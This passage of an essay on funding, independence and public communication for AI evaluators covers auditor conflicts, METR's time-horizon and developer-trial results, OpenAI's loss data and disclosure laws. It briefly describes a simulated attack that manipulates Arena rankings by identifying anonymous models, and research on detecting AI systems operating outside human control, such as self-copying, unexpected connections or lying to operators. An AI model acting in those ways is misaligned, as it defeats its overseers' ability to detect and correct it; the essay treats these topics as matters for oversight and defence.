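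A bettor doesn't need an insider to influence Arena's rankings, because anyone can vote. In 2025 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker could tell which model had written an anonymous answer more than 95 per cent of the time, and then move a model's rank with roughly a thousand votes. They worked with the site's developers, who added defences. The attack was a simulation, but a large enough betting market would make a real one profitable.

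Staff at METR or Epoch also see results before the public does, and could bet on them without altering any and without readers knowing. The financial press has long dealt with this problem by restricting what reporters may trade. A monitor could forbid staff to bet on any market its own figures might settle, require a second person to approve each change, and keep a public log of edits. The log would also help honest traders, who have good reason to study a source closely and may spot errors first.

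### Levies, public money and endowments

Companies that pay for their own audits usually choose the auditor, and accounting shows the danger of this. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. According to MINT Research, Brundage has the same worry about AI and is most confident that an explicit policy is better than drifting towards weak standards and money from the audited companies. He has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select".

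The best evidence for this rule comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 factories and published it in 2013. For some of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to the central fund. The rechecks may have mattered as much, and they are harder to do for an AI model that only one evaluator has seen.

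The choice is becoming urgent in Illinois, where SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. If each developer picks its own auditor, the law could create the market that Brundage warns about. AVERI supported the bill and could benefit from the demand for audits, although its policy bars it from accepting cash from the developers.

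Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as their counterparts in established industries are. That is reasonable, since donors who fund unpaid evaluations are subsidising some of the richest companies in the world. But in a July 2026 essay that MINT Research summarises, Apollo proposed that outsiders inspect how companies train their models, and doubted that companies would pay for this as a way of finding faults. Companies already look for the faults that bother them, and their own engineers are better placed to find those. Outsiders are most needed in the cases that companies have the least reason to examine.

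A compulsory levy avoids this, because the companies pay whether or not they want the test. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of about $100 billion by July 2026, so a levy of just 0.1 per cent would raise about $100 million a year, more than METR raised in its record six months of fundraising. Higgins has suggested a similar tax on technology companies' advertising revenue to support local and independent media.

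A compulsory levy reduces companies' influence over a monitor but increases the government's. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US regulator that inspects accounting firms, gets most of its income from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, but a government agency approves its budget. Direct public funding gives the government even more influence, and Yale's experience shows how quickly that funding can end. Multi-year grants from more than one government would be safer than a single annual contract.

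An endowment protects a monitor from pressure from any source, but it is expensive. If a fund can safely spend 4 per cent of its value each year, METR would need $375 million to pay for the $15 million of work it planned for 2026. Its $71 million would yield less than $3 million a year. An endowed monitor could also grow lazy, since nobody could punish it for poor work. A reserve that covers a year or two of spending, like Bellingcat's, is much cheaper and gives a monitor time to replace a funder who leaves.

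### The case for money from outside the industry

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) call for sustained funding from outside the AI industry, which they consider the most valuable structural change available. To study whether open-source methods could detect AI systems operating outside human control, they reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, human rights investigation and nuclear non-proliferation. They identified 12 kinds of trace that such a system might leave.

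Three of these seemed most promising. Monitors could collect conversations that users post online, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience did in its study of scheming. They could look for AI systems making unexpected connections to other computers or copying themselves. Or they could compare what an agent tells its operators with what it does. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international network of monitors, independent of the developers and of any single country, and think philanthropists could pay to start it now.

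The argument for independence is sound. A company has an interest in whether outsiders find that it has lost control of its system, so it would be unwise to let the company decide whether they have the money to look. But experts ranked non-industry money as the top priority based on their judgement, not on a comparison of how monitors with different funders have performed. Nobody has tested the detection methods on a confirmed case of lost control either, because there hasn't been one.

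Their own findings also show limits to what the money could buy. The interviewees had most confidence in watching the network traffic between agents and the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. Bollinger and colleagues say monitors can do this without privileged access, but they also say the cloud companies and model vendors are the ones who can see the traffic, and they ask for formal data-sharing arrangements. Donors could pay for the analysts, but unless a law required those companies to hand over the records, an outside monitor would still depend on them, and some of them also build frontier models.

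## Getting accurate findings to the public

A monitor with sound methods and secure funding can still fail if its findings are distorted before they reach people who won't read the original report. Some of the distortion happens in newsrooms and on social media, but some starts with the monitor's own wording.

### What people think AI can do

The best recent surveys cover only the United States. In 2026 YouGov asked Americans whether AI can currently think better or worse than various kinds of people. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* reports that 33 per cent thought it better than the average person, 29 per cent worse and 25 per cent about the same. Americans were almost equally divided over the average college professor (30 per cent better, 29 per cent worse), and those who thought AI better than the average computer programmer outnumbered those who thought it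 worse by 2 percentage points. Gaps this small are within the sampling error of an ordinary poll.

No test can show which side is right, because nobody has a scoring rule for "thinking". Questions about particular tasks are easier to check. Gallup found in 2026 that more Americans than before considered AI comparable to people at tasks ranging from driving to medical advice, but Americans overall still rated it worse at all of them. There is decent evidence that they are wrong about driving, for at least one system. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared 56.7 million miles of its trips with human driving in the same cities and found about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. But Waymo has an interest in that result, and poll respondents may have had other cars in mind.

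For software, the closest match is a 2025 question in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* about how AI will compare with professionals "a decade from now". In response, 44 per cent expected AI to be better at creating software, 20 per cent about equal and 19 per cent worse. About a year later, METR's tests suggested that the best models could complete about half of self-contained software tasks that take a person a week. This doesn't make AI equal to professionals, who also decide what to build and deal with vague requests, but the 19 per cent who expected AI to be worse already look too pessimistic about 2035.

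Researchers can also test the public directly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes an experiment, published in December 2026, in which US adults tried to identify AI-generated images. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and participants were right about 71 per cent of the time for early models from the company Midjourney but only 54 per cent for models released since 2025.

Many people realise that AI has surprised them. In a Quinnipiac (2026) poll released in March, 51 per cent of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38 per cent said about as fast and 8 per cent said more slowly. Most forecasters also underestimated its progress. People are less good at judging their own knowledge. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59 per cent said in August 2026 that they understood the basics of how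 AI works, up from 50 per cent in late 2024. Respondents also judged 12 statements about AI, and the results showed a gap between what they knew and what they thought they knew.

Pollsters can fall behind too. On 21 November, YouGov (2026) asked whether people expected AI to become capable of solving mathematics problems that defeat even the best mathematicians. According to Todd, AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems by then. Someone who had followed the news might well have wondered why the question was about the future.

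### How METR's chart became a headline

In February 2026, Sky News ran a story about METR's 14.5-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, five days after METR announced it. Local radio stations carried the story on their websites, including Coast FM, which published it as *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026).

According to the story, METR had found that AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months. METR had found that the length of the tasks was doubling, which does not mean that ability was doubling. The story left out the 14.5-hour estimate and its interval, but said the range was extremely large. It also quoted METR's Joel Becker saying the group was "increasingly nervous" about its measurements. Because the story hadn't given the estimate, it needed no correction when METR cut the figure to 12 hours in March.

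The reporter explained that the chart shows tasks on which a model fails as often as it succeeds, which many accounts leave out. But the reporter added that a business run by an AI that could complete a task half the time wouldn't last long. That treats 50 per cent as the model's general reliability, when it applies only to tasks as long as the horizon. On METR's corrected figures, Opus 4.6 would succeed four times in five at tasks of about 70 minutes, and more often at shorter ones. The reporter also wrote that progress "could just as easily be slowing down", which was too cautious, since METR estimated in January that horizons had been doubling faster since 2023 than over the longer period.

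A more common mistake is to read the horizon as how long an AI can work alone, when it measures the human labour that a model can replace. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, put this mistake first in a list of misreadings he wrote for METR. He also warned against reading the numbers too precisely. METR had given Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The figure also doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

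METR's wording made the mistake easy. In its summary of the 2025 paper, METR proposed measuring "the length of tasks AI agents can complete" and predicted agents that could "independently complete" software tasks that take people days or weeks. A reader who remembers "independently" and "weeks" will naturally picture an agent working for weeks. AI companies also publish similar-looking figures for how long their agents run. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had seen Claude Sonnet 4.5 stay focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. METR put the same model's horizon at just under two hours. Both figures can be true, because Anthropic reported how long the agent worked, while METR's horizon is based on how long the tasks take a person.

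Open-source investigators have less trouble getting accurate findings to the public because the image that presents their claim often includes the evidence for it. When Bellingcat publishes a frame from a video beside a satellite image and circles the matching buildings, anyone who sees the picture can check the match. A screenshot of METR's chart shows the result but not the tasks, the people METR timed or the success rate.

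In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the magazine Transformer, Nathan Witkin criticises more than the wording and argues that the chart supports almost no conclusions. METR had graded its tasks by how "messy" they were, meaning how closely they resembled difficult real work, and in the 2025 paper no model succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have led with that result. When METR compared its paid testers with the engineers who maintained its own code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. METR also paid the testers by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly.

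METR offered bonuses for speed, but they may have been too small. Suppose three people at $75 an hour do a task that takes two hours on average. The fastest would get a bonus of $150, so each person's expected bonus is about $50, but each could earn $75 by taking an extra hour. This incentive to work slowly disappears if testers can spend that hour on another paid task, which many probably could, since they did about four tasks each.

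Witkin's complaint about realism has held up well. METR's *Notes* reports a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. But the conclusion that the chart "cannot be saved" goes too far. One reader replied that the chart clearly contains some information and that the useful question is how much it should change one's mind. If the testers were slower than specialists by the same proportion on every task, the growth rate would not change, but Witkin answers that specialists might save more time on long tasks than on short ones. METR could test that by timing specialists on a sample of its long tasks.

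### The developers whom AI slowed down

METR's other famous result, from a trial published in July 2025, seems to point the opposite way. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools, mostly the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. But the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent.

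The setting was especially hard for AI. The developers already knew the code very well, so an assistant that didn't know it had little to add, and the projects had high standards that their maintainers had never fully written down. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) treats the result as a snapshot of one setting. The trial provided no evidence about beginners, unfamiliar code or later models.

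Press coverage varied in how much of this it kept. Reuters limited its headline to "some experienced software developers", while The Register wrote in its headline that AI coding tools make developers slower. People who thought AI was overhyped quoted the 19 per cent figure, and people who expected rapid progress quoted the time horizons. The two results are compatible, because an agent can be good at self-contained tasks with a clear test and still slow down someone fixing a program they know well.

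METR began a larger trial in August 2025. It estimated that AI now cut task time by 18 per cent for developers from the first study and by 4 per cent for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably do speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial no longer works well. Many developers refused to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the study. If they held back the tasks on which AI helped most, the trial underestimated the benefit.

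That leaves more reliance on self-reports. In a July note, METR (2026) cites self-reported gains of around fourfold from Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview and around twofold from its own survey, and urges caution about both. One reason for caution is that developers in the first trial thought their tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI when they actually took 1.19 times as long, an error of a factor of about 1.5. With the same error, a reported doubling would be a gain of about a third. Nobody knows whether people who use today's models misjudge by as much.

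In August 2025, a month after the first trial came out, METR published notes on the trade-offs in communicating surprising or nuanced findings. A publisher in METR's position can delay a surprising result until someone replicates it, but here that would have meant waiting seven months, and the tools in the trial were out of date by then. It can publish at once and rely on the full paper to explain the limits, but few people will read the paper. Or it can state the limits in the parts that people repeat, which makes the message duller.

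METR mostly took the last course. The paper's title specifies "Early-2025 AI" and "Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity", and the announcement includes a table of conclusions the trial does not support, such as the claim that AI fails to speed up most developers. This was much better than the wording of the time-horizon announcement. People still repeated "19 per cent slower" without the date or setting, because a single number is easier to remember than a table of caveats.

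### What outsiders did with OpenAI's loss data

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026) gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, figures that outsiders could never have measured themselves. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct word, averaged over a long text. OpenAI measured the loss on some of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

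GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of the announcement. The first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. These losses mean that the three models typically gave the right next piece of code a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively. The changes look small, and nobody could have predicted the mathematical ability from the loss.

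METR analysed the figures within two days. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to the data for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This sevenfold difference depends heavily on splitting the period at February 2026. Averaged over the whole period since 2022, the fitted lines fall by about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the rate before the split.

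Other outsiders soon found reasons for caution. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's account, OpenAI had also failed to scale up its pretraining in the two years before that. The steep fall could then be OpenAI catching up, in which case it should level off. gw doesn't claim to know this but thinks METR should have included the explanation. OpenAI's next few models will help show whether it is right, and an unreleased OpenAI model already has a lower loss than the rest.

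*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports two technical doubts. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't adjust for the change, its later models look worse compared with GPT-4 than they really are. That would make the early slope too flat and the factor of seven too large.

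Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. Within eight days, outsiders had tested how well such a limit might work. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared open-weight models with the same loss and found that their scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose 52 per cent as fast as the best open models' scores (interval 35 to 75 per cent). Better training after pretraining presumably explains much of that rise. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

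Outsiders used thirteen numbers to measure a trend, propose a rival explanation and test a policy, but they couldn't repeat the measurement because the text is OpenAI's private code. Raschka would also like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from using more compute. The losses would be easier to compare across companies if an outside body kept a secret collection of newly written text and each company reported its models' loss on it per character instead of per token.

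### A standard summary for every claim

The simplest remedy for lost caveats is a short summary that goes wherever the claim goes, including onto the image of a chart. For the developer trial it might read:

In early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI (95% interval 2–39%). METR, which takes no money from AI companies, tested 16 developers on 246 tasks in large projects they knew well. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR did not test beginners, unfamiliar code or later models, and data from February 2026 suggest that AI now saves time.

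Monitors and companies could start writing these summaries now. Each would take perhaps an hour, and the larger drawback is that a careful claim attracts less attention. The supporting evidence comes from medicine. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 British university press releases with the resulting news and found that newspapers exaggerated far more often when the press release had done so. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin tested a one-page table of a drug's benefits and harms against the usual advertising text. With the table, 68 per cent of people chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31 per cent without it. Nobody has run a similar trial for AI claims, but one would be cheap.

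A summary can't correct a claim that was already wrong, and a company could fill one in selectively, but an editor could at least see which lines the company left blank.

### Regular reports on internal models

Public tests miss models that companies use only internally, so companies have to supply information about them. In January 2025 METR argued that models can be dangerous before anyone outside the company can use them. That June it published its views on what companies should share about the risks of frontier models. It later planned to request this information regularly and combine its assessments of individual companies into public reports on the whole industry. It has also tried a less demanding method, a checklist of questions for OpenAI about GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading.

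In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) want companies to track how far AI automates their own research. They think outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable. They also understand that companies hesitate because the first to publish helps its competitors and may attract regulators. Pachocki admitted that publishing helps competitors. But 12 days later Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss curve, which suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt another's.

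California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries, because the law exempts them from disclosure. When a developer redacts a document it must publish, it has to describe the redaction and the reasons for it as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

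The duty to publish covers only models above the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, which leaves a large gap. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the threshold, so the law apparently didn't require Anthropic to publish reports on them, though Anthropic publishes such reports anyway.

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice also send the EU's AI Office a detailed report before they put a model on the market. They need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. These duties mostly apply to models sold in Europe, so a company that kept its best model for its own researchers would have much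 less to report.

In both places, then, regulators get more information than the public does. As a modest reform, companies could publish part of what they already have to write: the date on which staff first used the best internal model, its results on a few common tests, and any large change since the previous report. The extra work would be small for companies of this size. A law could set the same publication date for all of them, so that none had to go first.

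### A public register of claims and corrections

Outdated figures keep circulating because nobody tells the people who copied them that the figures have changed. A register could give each important claim a permanent page with its source, date, current value and any corrections. A reader who found METR's old figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in a news article could look it up and see that it had changed. The register could also list rumours when they appear, so that someone could count how many are never borne out, which nobody does now.

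A university or a group of newsrooms could run the register without any company's permission. At the $460,000 per person that AVERI budgeted, a staff of three would cost about $1.4 million a year. The main risk is that the register falls out of date, which would be worse than having none because people would trust it.

The best evidence for registering tests in advance again comes from medicine. From 2000, researchers had to register large heart-disease trials funded by the US government before they saw the results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that 17 of 30 such trials published before then had reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other practices changed too, but registration makes it harder to run several analyses and report the best. An AI register would have the same effect only if companies entered their tests before running them. If Meta had been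 required to list 27 versions of Llama 4 in advance, readers would have known that the one it advertised was selected from many. Companies are unlikely to register tests voluntarily, but a leaderboard could make it a condition of entry.

### Protected channels for employees

Employees may be the only people who can reveal facts that a company will never put in its reports, such as a test result that managers decided not to mention. In a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees had brought 17 per cent to light, more than auditors (10 per cent) or the financial regulator (7 per cent). AI companies have sometimes discouraged their staff from speaking. In 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or risk losing their shares. The company then dropped the demand.

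SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. Since August 2026 EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has its own reporting tool. But SB 53 offers little help to someone who tells a journalist that an unreleased model is far better than the company has admitted, because understating a model's ability isn't necessarily dangerous or illegal.

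Lawmakers could extend the protection to any employee who corrects a false public statement about a model's capabilities, provided the employee goes to a regulator or an approved evaluator rather than straight to the press. That condition would limit the loss of trade secrets. The recipient would need enough technical staff to check the report, since an anonymous source starts with an F on the Admiralty Code (reliability cannot be judged), regardless of what the report contains.

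### Publishing government test results

Government institutes can test models before release without depending on the companies for money. If they published results in a standard form, the public would have a second set of measurements on the day the company published its own. Governments would have to pay for the tests and withhold details that could help someone build a weapon.

In Britain, where testing is voluntary, a company that dislikes its published results can decline the next test. Anthropic's refusal in September shows that companies can decline even when there is no duty to publish results. The institute could respond by listing the models it asked to test but didn't get access to. Compulsory testing would be a stronger response but needs legislation.

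The delay in releasing the Pentagon's nuclear stockpile totals for 2018 and 2019 shows the weakness of letting a government decide whether and when to publish. Governments buy AI systems and promote their own AI industries, so they also have reasons to delay bad news about AI. An institute that tests AI systems could guard against such delays by announcing the publication date for its results before it runs the test.
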